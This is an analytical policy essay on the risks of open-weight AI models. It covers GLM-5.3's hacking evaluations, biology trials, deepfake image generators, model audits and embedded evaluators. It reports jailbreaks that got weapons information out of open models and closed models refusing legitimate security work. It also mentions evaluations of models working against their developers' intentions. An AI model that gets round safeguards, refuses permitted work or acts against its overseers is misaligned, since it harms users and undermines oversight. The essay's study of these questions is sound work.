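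*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) presented Anthropic's results on September 29. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in 56 (14%). The difference is small enough to be due to chance. Anthropic lets only selected organizations use Mythos, so the comparison suggests that releasing GLM-5.3 gave many more people access to an ability that already existed.

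Comparing GLM-5.3 with earlier open models shows more clearly what its release added. On an Anthropic test in which a model has to take control of a running program, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4 of 100 tasks and Mythos at 6. Kimi K3, which anyone could already download, and GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3's predecessor, both scored zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. With so few successes, GLM-5.3's lead over any one of these models could be chance, but it is consistent with the other results.

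Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 as an attacker might. In a day, with less than an hour of one researcher's attention, the model found previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an exploit that could read files on a user's computer. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, built an exploit from two publicly known flaws in eight hours, for $20.40. The researchers were professionals who knew what to ask for, so the time they saved is weak evidence of what a beginner could do. Anthropic also reported that GLM-5.3's safeguards were much easier to get around than those on its own Claude models.

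CAISI had published its assessment on September 17. It called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet released, about four months behind the American frontier. Some of the American models in that comparison were available only to vetted users. In its separate evaluation of Kimi K3, CAISI switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full abilities, although the public gets those models with the safeguards on. If it did the same with GLM-5.3, the four-month gap is in raw ability. A criminal who has only the public version of a closed model might already find GLM-5.3 more useful.

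### Checking Anthropic's claims

Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic sells closed models, so it benefits when people think a free competitor is dangerous. The article also notes that running a modified GLM-5.3 at a useful speed would take enormous computing power. That would stop someone with only a laptop, but a criminal gang could rent the machines.

CAISI doesn't sell models, although it is part of a government competing with China. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, October 30, 2026) describes a different test, run by the research organization Epoch AI. It examined the "patch gap", the period after programmers publish a fix but before users receive it, when anyone can read the fix and work out what was wrong. GLM-5.3 used this information to attack all six versions of the Firefox browser released between September 17 and October 26.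 In each case, a person only had to visit a web page for the attacker to get a file from their computer.

Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. Ament and colleagues say they imitated an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, but they spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including building a realistic practice environment. An attacker would not need to repeat all of that work but would need some of the same skill. A similar attempt to attack Chrome cost the researchers about $100,000 and failed.

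The attacks on the most recent versions of Firefox depended on a second flaw that nobody had published. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and Mozilla fixed it in the version released on October 27. The experiment demonstrated a cheap attack, but it also led to a fix that made further attacks harder.

Irregular, a company that tests AI security, got more modest results. GLM-5.3 completed three of the company's 13 simulated attacks at least once, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Each attack had several stages, such as getting into a protected service and then moving through the network. No other openly available model had done as well in Irregular's tests. OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten attacks, but the tests weren't identical.

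The security company Hacktron tested AI models on a real flaw that became public in October. The flaw affected PHP, a programming language behind a large share of the world's websites, and an attack that works on one site usually has to be adapted for the next. Closed frontier models adapted the attack in hours, while the open models Hacktron tested never did, according to its *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on*. The company expects the gap to shrink.

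Anthropic's main claim therefore has independent support. GLM-5.3 can do work that used to require an expert, and more of it than earlier open models could. But its success varies greatly between targets, and none of these tests measured how many more thefts or lockouts from hospital computers would result.

### What happened after the release

Lambert wrote a few weeks after the release that people who feared open weights had made a testable prediction that models like GLM-5.3 would cripple important computer systems. He saw little public evidence that much had changed, and thought the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Mythos had leaked in April. After October's run of critical flaws, he said he largely stood by this but was nervous about it, and he no longer thought "fine" was the right word for an expensive and turbulent adjustment. He also pointed out that building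 an exploit is only one step in an attack. Someone with the Firefox exploit still needs to get people to visit the web page.

October was a bad month for cybersecurity. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #84* cites a Reuters report that a cybercriminal had used AI agents to break into more than 100 companies. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, detected millions of attempts to exploit flaws in PHP, but far fewer succeeded. Hacktron describes one campaign that took control of 24 firewalls, two of them belonging to an organization affiliated with the US government. The investigators found signs that the attackers had used AI tools, but no direct evidence that AI had written the exploit.

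It is hard to blame much of this on open weights. Researchers used closed models from OpenAI and Google to find the PHP flaws. Mother Jones' *AI helped find a critical bug affecting huge swathes of the internet* (2026) recounts a report by The Information, published the day the flaws became public, that hackers had largely automated attacks on 400 financial institutions in Latin America with help from models made by Anthropic, Elon Musk's AI company and Moonshot. Of the three companies, Moonshot is the one known for publishing its weights.

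Public reports of misuse are also biased, because developers can report the misuse of closed models but usually can't see what criminals do with open ones. The security specialist Joshua Saxe considers this privacy the main attraction of open models for criminals. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, written before GLM-5.3 was released, he wrote that no single task limits most of the criminal economy, and that it would gain more from private agents that help at every stage of an attack. If he is right, tests of exploit-building miss much of the danger, and a lack of reported cases isn't very reassuring.

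These tests and events weaken the 2024 judgment by Kapoor and colleagues that open models added little risk in automated bug-finding. GLM-5.3 can often build a working exploit, a step that fuzzers leave to a person. The Latin American case also makes it harder to maintain their claim that no criminals are known to have automated the work with open models. Their expectation that defenders would gain more than attackers is still disputed. Their judgment was reasonable for Llama 2, but it shouldn't be applied to models released two years later.

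### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Defenders have used AI to find thousands of software flaws. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program to give selected organizations access to Mythos, found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before anyone could download a comparable model. In October, an unreleased OpenAI model examined Linux, the operating system on most servers, and produced 948 working exploits that would give an ordinary user complete control of a machine. Each cost about $1,300, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), while a hacking contest has paid $20,000 for one. OpenAI is reporting the flaws to Linux's maintainers and sending them fixes.

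Repairs take longer, even when the fix is small. Fixing another Linux flaw, for which Claude wrote a working exploit, meant changing only four lines. The maintainers fixed the main versions in the middle of October, but at the end of the month the developers of two widely used editions, Ubuntu and Red Hat, still listed them as vulnerable. One researcher found about 2.1 million servers with the relevant feature exposed and saw signs that somebody was already looking for them. Hackaday had not seen mass attacks by then, and suggested that the flaw might be harder to exploit than its severity rating implied.

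Volunteers did much of the repair work on PHP. Sundararajan explains in *Black October* that details of the exploit leaked before the volunteers had finished, so they were racing attackers. Their first fixes also left out older versions of PHP, which many sites still use. Amazon had recorded an attempted attack four days before the official announcement and couldn't say how the attacker had learned about the flaw.

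Every published fix briefly helps attackers, but they can no longer exploit the flaw on computers that have installed it. A browser that updates itself every week is soon protected, while a hospital that can't restart its machines without canceling operations may take months. Better AI could therefore make large technology companies safer and small institutions less safe, which is one reason a single verdict on whether AI favors attackers or defenders isn't very informative. Ament and colleagues decline to give one. Zhang cites an early poll in which experts leaned toward attackers having the advantage, at least in the short term.

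Open weights affect both attackers and defenders. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, it argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools for defense, not just a few closed-model companies, Baptista and Chen report. The PHP volunteers are the kind of people it had in mind, but finding more flaws wouldn't have helped them much that week, when they were short of time and people. An open model that writes and checks fixes would be more useful to them than one that is good at exploits, though in practice the same model usually does both.

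The 10,000 flaws found through Glasswing suggest that delaying a release by a few months can help a lot, but a hospital may still not have fixed a flaw that someone has found and reported.

### What the Hugging Face case can show

Supporters of open weights have one especially good example of defensive use, Hugging Face's investigation of the July 2026 attack. Closed models refused some of the work, including reverse engineering (taking software apart to learn how it works), so the staff used open-weight models instead. Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable were among the models that refused, according to CBS News.

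This shows that safeguards on closed models can hinder defenders. Hugging Face encountered the refusals during an emergency, when it had little time to persuade a supplier that its request was legitimate.

But a single case can't show how often this happens, how much damage the refusals did, or that publishing weights was the only way to help. Anthropic and OpenAI both run programs that give vetted defenders earlier or fuller access to their models, and a company that had already joined one might not have been blocked. These programs would be less help to a company too small to be invited, and Hugging Face might have had its own reasons not to rely on OpenAI's models while it investigated OpenAI's agents.

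Hugging Face also has a stake in the debate, though nobody seems to dispute its account. More importantly, the models it used already existed in July. The case therefore supports keeping models of that ability available to defenders, but it offers little evidence on whether a developer should publish a much stronger one.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The evidence on biological weapons is thinner, because nobody can run a realistic test of an attack. The closest thing is a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026. The researchers gave 153 people with little experience laboratory tasks that stood in for some of the work of making a virus. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet.

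In the group with AI, 5.2% of participants (about four of 77) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% (about five of 76) in the group without it. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have had the higher completion rate.

With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a large effect in either direction. A standard calculation from those numbers gives a range from AI cutting the success rate by more than three-quarters to nearly tripling it. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The trial therefore doesn't show that AI made people worse at laboratory work, or that AI is harmless.

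The result is evidence against the strongest claims about AI in 2025. If those models had turned novices into competent virologists, far more than four people should have finished. Most people in both groups failed, which suggests that handling living cells takes practice that neither a chatbot nor a website can easily supply. That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that much of the protection lies outside the model.

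The trial provides little evidence about current models, which are considerably more capable, or about people who already have some training. It compared models with the internet, so it wasn't designed to measure what publishing a model's weights adds to offering the same model as a service. But if the models available in mid-2025 gave novices little help, releasing the weights of a similar model would probably have added little to what novices could do.

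### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, and what has come since

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make it as dangerous as possible, because its researchers expected that somebody else would try. They trained it further on biology problems and hacking challenges, then compared it with other open and closed models. Even then, it did worse overall than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of biological risk.

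Zhang reports that the larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed model on questions about laboratory know-how and troubleshooting. Two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, did about as well, and the best models scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. The researchers judged the added risk small but concluded that the release could add some new biological capability.

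Near-expert scores are hard to reconcile with a trial in which about one person in 20 finished the work. Reliability critics' explanation for GPT-4's bar exam result may also apply here. A model can answer written questions about why an experiment failed and still be of limited use to a beginner who doesn't notice the failure. The trial is therefore better evidence about novices, while OpenAI's study is better evidence for comparing releases. An experienced biologist who could act on the model's answers might benefit more than either result suggests.

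Newer tests mostly measure which questions a model will answer. In July 2026 CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models it was compared with. CBS News reports that the security company Mindgard spent a week getting Kimi 2.6, another open-weight model, to produce information about biological and chemical weapons. By CBS's account, Mindgard didn't compare the answers with search engine results or check whether the instructions would work. Kapoor and colleagues criticized the same omission in 2024. Such tests can show that a safeguard is weak, but repeating the novice trial with current models, including an open-weight one, would reveal much more about the danger.

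### Sexual images of real people

The case that open weights add risk is stronger for abusive sexual images than for hacking or biology. People already make these images with small image generators that companies published years ago, so the argument doesn't depend on a forecast about AI.

In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Will Hawkins and his colleagues at the University of Oxford found almost 35,000 publicly available versions of open image generators that had been fine-tuned to produce pictures of a particular person. People had downloaded these models about 15 million times since late 2022. Women were the subjects of 96% of the models. The women ranged from celebrities to people with small followings on social media. Many of the models were meant for making sexual images without the subject's consent.

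This evidence is specifically about open weights, because people need the original weights to make and share these versions. The baseline is also easier to set than it is for hacking, because Photoshop didn't come with a ready-made model of the victim. The download count doesn't measure how many images people made, and some downloads may have been innocent or repeated.

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds images of child sexual abuse and has them removed, identified 3,440 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2025, up from 13 the year before. Its analysts thought offenders were adapting freely available models. The increase partly reflects better video generators, and perhaps more searching, so open weights can't explain all of it.

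Closed models can also produce abusive images when a company doesn't take enough care. Around the beginning of 2026, users of the social network X got its closed model, Grok, to undress women and children in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days. That is probably more than many open models have ever produced. But after governments protested, X could restrict the feature for everyone at once, which nobody can do with a model that people have downloaded.

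The policies that catastrophic-risk advocates usually propose would do little about abusive images. A threshold based on biological weapons or cyberattacks, like the one in Anthropic's draft bill, wouldn't affect a small image generator. Developers can still release future models and make them harder to misuse by removing sexual images and pictures of children from the training data.

The only remaining option for models already in circulation is to act against the people and websites that share them. In May 2025 Civitai, where Hawkins and his colleagues had found most of the models in their study, banned models of real people after pressure from payment companies. Users had saved copies, and within months 404 Media reported that more than 5,000 of the models had reappeared on Hugging Face.

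## What auditors can learn with and without a model's weights

Epoch AI didn't need Z.ai's permission to attack Firefox with GLM-5.3, because anyone can download the model. Reliability critics want outsiders to have the same freedom with other models. But a developer can let auditors examine a closed model closely without publishing its weights. If auditors could learn enough that way, outsiders could scrutinize a dangerous model without an irreversible release, and the two camps would have less to disagree about.

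### From queries to training records

Most outsiders can only send a closed model queries and read its answers. This is black-box access, the lowest level of access that Casper, Kolt and colleagues compared in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). An auditor can use it to measure how often a model answers questions incorrectly, or to try to get past its safeguards with prompts. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least this much access, because the answers are concrete evidence about the particular system being audited.

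Querying a model shows only how it responds to the questions auditors thought to ask. A model that passes a thousand tests may still fail when a user phrases something oddly, or it may contain a backdoor, a hidden trigger that sets off bad behavior. When a closed service refuses a request, the auditor can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked it. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault.

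Some services can return the probability the model gave to each possible next word along with the answer. These probabilities can show that the model was almost as likely to write "no allergies" as "allergic to penicillin", even if the answer sounds confident. An auditor trying to provoke a failure can also use them to see which changes to a question make the failure more likely. The auditor still can't see most of the model's internal calculation.

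A developer can go further and let auditors run their own programs on the weights but not copy them, either through a controlled connection or in a secure room. Auditors can then calculate gradients, which measure how a small change in each part of the input would alter the output, and use them to find failures more efficiently than by guessing. They can look for the cause of a mistake in the activations, the numbers a model computes while producing an answer. They can also fine-tune the model to check whether it has a dangerous ability that doesn't appear in normal use.

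Downloading a model's weights adds little to what an auditor can do with supervised access. In a comparison of techniques by Casper and colleagues, the only thing full access adds is the ability to copy the weights. Anyone with a copy can keep testing for as long as they like and can share it with others, who can do the same. But a catastrophic-risk advocate can point out that a developer could allow all of these tests without publishing the weights.

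To answer some questions, auditors need information that isn't in the weights, such as the training data, the developer's own test results and records of how people use the model. Most open-weight developers keep much of this private. Someone who has downloaded a model may therefore know less about how it was made than an auditor with access to a closed developer's files knows about that developer's model.

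| Access | What an auditor can test | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Error rates on chosen questions, and whether simple tricks get around the safeguards | Why the model fails, and rare failures that nobody looked for |
| Queries with added technical outputs | How close the model came to a different answer | Most of the internal calculation |
| Supervised work on internals | Causes of some failures, and abilities that fine-tuning brings out | Training data and records, and anything the developer rules out |
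| Downloaded weights | The same things, for as long as the auditor likes | Training data, the developer's records and any filters around its own service |
| Weights with training data and records | Whether the model saw the test questions in training, and where some faults began | Whatever nobody recorded |

While lobbying the European Union over its planned AI law in 2021, Google said there would always be better ways to check a system than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, but there is some truth in it. Customers usually buy a model with filters, instructions and other software around it, so someone who tests only the weights isn't testing what customers use. Auditors should query the finished product even when they have every other kind of access.

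Audits would still be inexact with better access. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, says it is very hard to use a test to learn much about how a model will behave in other settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, thinks they are becoming less accurate as AI systems get more complex.

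### A hospital tests a model that summarizes patient notes

Suppose a hospital wants to use a model to summarize patients' notes. The numbers in this example are invented.

The hospital can estimate the model's error rate with queries alone. It runs 1,000 old notes through the model and asks doctors to compare each summary with the original. Twenty summaries, or 2%, contain a serious mistake, such as a missing allergy. With a sample of this size, the true rate is probably between 1.3% and 3.1%.

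The sample could easily miss a rarer fault. If the model confuses two drugs with similar names in one note out of 5,000, there is an 82% chance that the sample contains no examples of the error. An auditor who can work on the model's internals could search for wording that causes this kind of confusion instead of waiting to come across it, although the search might fail too.

Now a second hospital tests what it believes is the same model and finds mistakes in 5% of summaries. If both hospitals used the same downloaded file and settings, they can largely rule out a change in the model and look for another explanation, such as differences in how their doctors write. The second hospital can run the test on its own notes, without seeing the first hospital's confidential ones.

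The first hospital then notices that 400 of its 1,000 test notes came from a public collection of anonymized records. The model made two of its 20 mistakes on those notes, a rate of 0.5%, and the other 18 on the 600 notes from the hospital's own files, a rate of 3%. Contamination could explain the difference, in which case 3% is the better estimate for new patients. But the public notes may just have been easier to summarize, and the hospital can't easily tell which explanation is right without the training data.

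None of this shows what happens once doctors start using the summaries. At an error rate of 3%, 1,500 of the 50,000 summaries written each year will contain a serious mistake. If doctors catch 90% of the mistakes, 150 get through, but if they come to trust the summaries and catch only 20%, 1,200 get through with the same model. To find out how many they catch, the hospital has to record how often doctors open the original note and what they correct.

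Reliability critics worry most about people trusting systems that fail. Publishing the weights doesn't help produce these records, and may make some of them harder to collect. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* points out that researchers struggle to follow how people use open-weight models because the use is so spread out. The provider of a closed model might notice that 20 hospitals had complained about the same mistake, but it would have to choose to look and to tell others what it found.

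### Audits that needed weights, data or records

Courts hearing copyright cases may need to know how much of a book a model has memorized. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper and colleagues (2025) went through well-known books passage by passage and calculated how likely a model was to continue each passage word for word. Meta's Llama 3 models had memorized some books about ten times as thoroughly as the researchers had estimated for the worst case. The researchers then reconstructed a highly memorized book by giving the model one passage from it and letting it continue.

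This method needs the probability of every word. Anyone can calculate these probabilities from downloaded weights, but a closed service may not reveal them. Even so, queries can sometimes be enough. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that researchers got four whole books, nearly word for word, out of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a closed model. The books included *1984* and the first Harry Potter book, both still under copyright in the United States.

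An auditor can prove that a model has memorized a book without having its weights. Showing with queries that a model *hasn't* memorized one is much harder, because a refusal or a filter may be hiding the text. Likewise, if queries reveal no dangerous abilities, the auditor may just not have asked the right question.

Other audits needed the training data. In 2023 researchers at Stanford examined LAION-5B, a public list of links to billions of images that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion, and found more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. Someone with only the model's weights might have suspected that such images were in the training data, but couldn't have listed the links to remove.

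Investigating the Hugging Face attack required records of what the agents had done in July, which a copy of the weights wouldn't have provided. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, worked on the investigation with Redwood Research inside OpenAI. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, they planned to spend two days there but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of the agents' transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. They could discover those gaps only because OpenAI had let them in.

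### Structured access and protection for testers

OpenAI describes an early version of structured access in *Strengthening safety with external testing*. The company has let outside groups test unfinished versions of its models since GPT-4, and the tests for GPT-5 covered areas including hacking, deception and the planning of laboratory work. As far as Casper and colleagues could tell from public information in early 2024, companies had given outside testers only query access and some documentation.

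Casper and colleagues think developers could also safely let auditors work on the weights under supervision, on legal terms like those auditors already accept in other industries. This would address many of developers' worries about theft.

Many testers have no agreement with the developer and use an ordinary account, which the developer can close. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) warns that a company's terms may also prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", which much normal testing involves. It recommends a safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers unless there is evidence that they broke the company's rules for research.

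In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre and colleagues (2024) had proposed that companies make a legal promise of this kind, along with a technical one not to suspend researchers' accounts for honest testing. They welcome programs that let outsiders apply for early access or free computing, but argue that a safe harbor would make research less dependent on the companies.

This seems a modest request, and it would help people AI companies are unlikely to invite, such as a nurse who has noticed a pattern of bad summaries. But it would protect only the testing that people can already do with queries. Companies would also need a way to distinguish researchers trying to extract instructions for a weapon from criminals posing as researchers.

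### What has happened to the September pledges

On September 12, 2026, Amodei pledged to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same and give evaluators "employee-like access". The idea is that evaluators can learn more by watching a model develop during training and talking to the people building it than by testing it shortly before release.

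Within a week, Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic conceded that no standards yet existed for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, noted that Anthropic would pay Accenture itself, while saying that pooled or government money would be better. Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. That is awkward because a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't do other significant business with the labs they assess.

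The arrangement with METR goes further. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. Six METR researchers got company computers, office space and internal tools, and Anthropic's staff may share information with them much as they would with a colleague, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* lists customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models as off limits. Keeping customer data private protects patients, but it also means METR couldn't study that data to learn how doctors use a summary.

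OpenAI took longer and offered less, announcing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the four organizations can see unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to some of the staff, depending on the assessment. In some respects this access is far more than anyone gets by downloading gpt-oss, which OpenAI published without its training data.

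Employees get more access than this, however. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complains in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organizations seem to be free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

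Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the four organizations but concludes that the program doesn't meet Altman's commitment. That seems fair. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it may still keep the promise, but it has no deadline for doing so.

### Who chooses the auditors, and what they may publish

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. But banks must accept the examiners they are sent, while Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Goodfire's work at OpenAI, for example, is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and The Information has reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work. Goodfire may still find serious faults, but a skeptic is unlikely to accept it as an independent check.

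Evaluators' publication rights have improved since the companies began negotiating. Reuters' sources said that as late as October 5 both companies wanted strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators published, although Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. By mid-October, Anthropic had agreed that it couldn't veto METR's findings. It can require METR to remove information in a few narrow categories, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs approval to publish.

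Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is more restrictive. OpenAI can ask Apollo to leave out confidential evidence, though it can't ask for cuts simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo is allowed to say so, but readers still wouldn't know what was left out.

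A METR report from November shows that a company can redact much of an evaluation even when the evaluators reach their own conclusions. METR found that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the company "redacted a lot" and that this makes METR's work harder to check. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR says the redacted material includes some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk. The investigation predates the embedded program and was separate from it, but the same conflict between redaction and outside checking will probably recur there.

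McCandlish said the information was cut because it was commercially valuable and because it could have shown other developers how to go faster. Catastrophic-risk advocates should take the second reason seriously, because faster development is one of the things they fear. Reliability critics can reasonably reply that the public now has to trust METR instead of Anthropic. That is an improvement, since METR doesn't sell models, but other researchers still can't repeat the analysis. Irene Solaiman, who runs policy at Hugging Face, made the related point that repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

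### What happens if a company changes its mind

Neither company has to keep inviting these evaluators. The White House accord that AI executives signed in September calls for independent evaluation but is voluntary and doesn't explain how evaluation should work. Apollo's assessment is due to last four months. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, "whether explicitly or implicitly", that getting access means giving something up.

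METR and Redwood stood by their report on the Hugging Face attack and said that, apart from the nonpublic information OpenAI redacted, the company's feedback hadn't led them to remove anything important to their conclusions. But they also said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had shaped their decisions as they drafted, edited and redacted the report. That risk can influence auditors even without a threat from the developer. A researcher who tests a downloaded model has much less reason to worry about this, because the developer can't take the file back.

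Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI disputes this. Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, the evaluators who arrived in November may learn less from them, whatever the reason for the firings.

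### Whether this would satisfy reliability critics

Such access would satisfy critics on some points. If a critic objects that outsiders can't check a company's claims about an unreleased model, having a METR researcher work inside Anthropic addresses that better than publishing the weights, which would arrive months later and without the company's records.

But these evaluators are mostly looking for other problems. OpenAI's first assessments cover whether models work against their developers' intentions and whether safeguards would detect this, not how often a model leaves an allergy out of a summary. Accenture may come closer to testing for such errors, since Anthropic expects it to draw on its knowledge of how businesses use AI. Still, a few dozen invited specialists can't replace the many people who might test a published model for their own purposes. After DeepSeek released R1, for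 instance, Goodfire and other outsiders could do safety research on a model close to the frontier without an invitation.

A law could fix many of the weaknesses. It could have a public body choose the auditors and pay them from a fund that every developer contributes to, and it could bar developers from ending an audit early. Reliability critics who mainly want trustworthy evidence might then accept that the most capable models stay closed.

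Besides wanting evidence, Narayanan and Kapoor object to a few companies deciding what everyone else's AI may do. Suppose an audit finds that the hospital's model overlooks allergies when doctors abbreviate them. With an open-weight model, the hospital could pay someone to fine-tune it and test the result the next week. With a closed model, it would usually have to report the fault and wait for the developer, which might have more important customers. The hospital's own repair could introduce new mistakes, and a developer's repair would reach every hospital using the model at once. But only the developer could decide to fix a closed model, however good the auditors were. A catastrophic-risk advocate could reasonably answer that a hospital needs this freedom with a model that summarizes notes well, which doesn't have to be the most capable model in the world.

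## Whether open weights reduce the power of large AI companies

A hospital that can repair its own model doesn't have to wait for the developer, but it still has to get its chips from somebody, and probably from Nvidia. In the July letter, Microsoft and the other signatories wrote that the competition open weights create keeps the gains of AI from being "concentrated in a few hands". Whether that is true depends on the kind of power, and there are at least four:

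- power over how a model behaves
- power over what people pay to use it
- power over who may use it at all
- power over the computing hardware it runs on

### How a model behaves

Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with extra safeguards, on June 9, 2026. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), the service passed questions that looked risky to an older model and told the user. It also switched models when a request looked like distillation, but without telling the user. Researchers objected that Anthropic was secretly giving them worse answers, and two days after the launch the company apologized and made these switches visible too.

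Andy Konwinski, who co-founded the software company Databricks, argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that the apology missed the real problem, which was that "they assumed the decision was theirs to make". Databricks signed the July letter, so he isn't a neutral observer, but his account isn't the only evidence for the incident.

When a user runs an open-weight model on their own computer, its developer cannot change that copy. The user can also retrain it to behave differently, and Kapoor and colleagues think that customized versions may be less likely to all fail in the same way.

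This only works if people customize their models, which takes time and some skill. A million users who download the same model and don't change it are still accepting one company's choices. They can reject the choices they notice, but they may not notice how the company has shaped the model's answers about politics or medicine.

Of the four kinds of power, this is probably the one that open weights disperse most directly. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) gives an example. Closed models often refuse to help security specialists who have written permission to attack a client's systems, so the specialists run open models on their own machines. The firm would prefer closed services to give such people more access and hold them accountable for it, but the provider would still decide who qualifies.

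### What people pay

At the 90% margins that the investor said dominant labs might keep, a company spends $1 running a model for every $10 it charges. If the weights became public, a rival with the same running costs could charge $2 and still make money, and the first company would have to cut its price or lose customers.

Together and Amazon's Bedrock are among the services that host open models. A customer that dislikes one host's price can move to another and keep the same model, so its tests and instructions should mostly still work. A customer that switches from one closed model to another has to check everything again.

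Some evidence suggests that customers save money. Revolut reported a 90% cut in its coding costs, and Cybernews reports that the German software company SAP replaced some of the most expensive models in its products with cheaper open-weight ones. Nearly six in ten senior executives at large companies told the consulting firm Capgemini that they planned to use more of these cheaper models over the next year.

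This evidence doesn't measure the effect of publishing weights very well. Revolut and SAP changed models, so part of the saving may come from a smaller model or a developer with lower prices. The executives were only describing their plans. A better test would track the price of one model before and after its developer published the weights, and compare what different hosts charged for it.

Cheap hosting also raises the question of who will pay for the next model. In the invented example, the host that charges $2 contributes nothing to training, and Konwinski puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions. Kapoor and colleagues point out that developers of open models also generally lack the records of how people use their models, which closed developers learn from.

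If selling a model doesn't pay for training it, the money has to come from elsewhere, such as chip sales, advertising or a government. Open weights may therefore lower prices while leaving the supply of new models dependent on organizations that are already rich. Lower prices would still help customers, but their bargaining power would last only as long as someone had a reason to keep releasing new weights.

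### Who may use a model

On June 12, three days after Fable's launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied both inside and outside the United States, and it included Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company could comply only by switching off both models for everyone.

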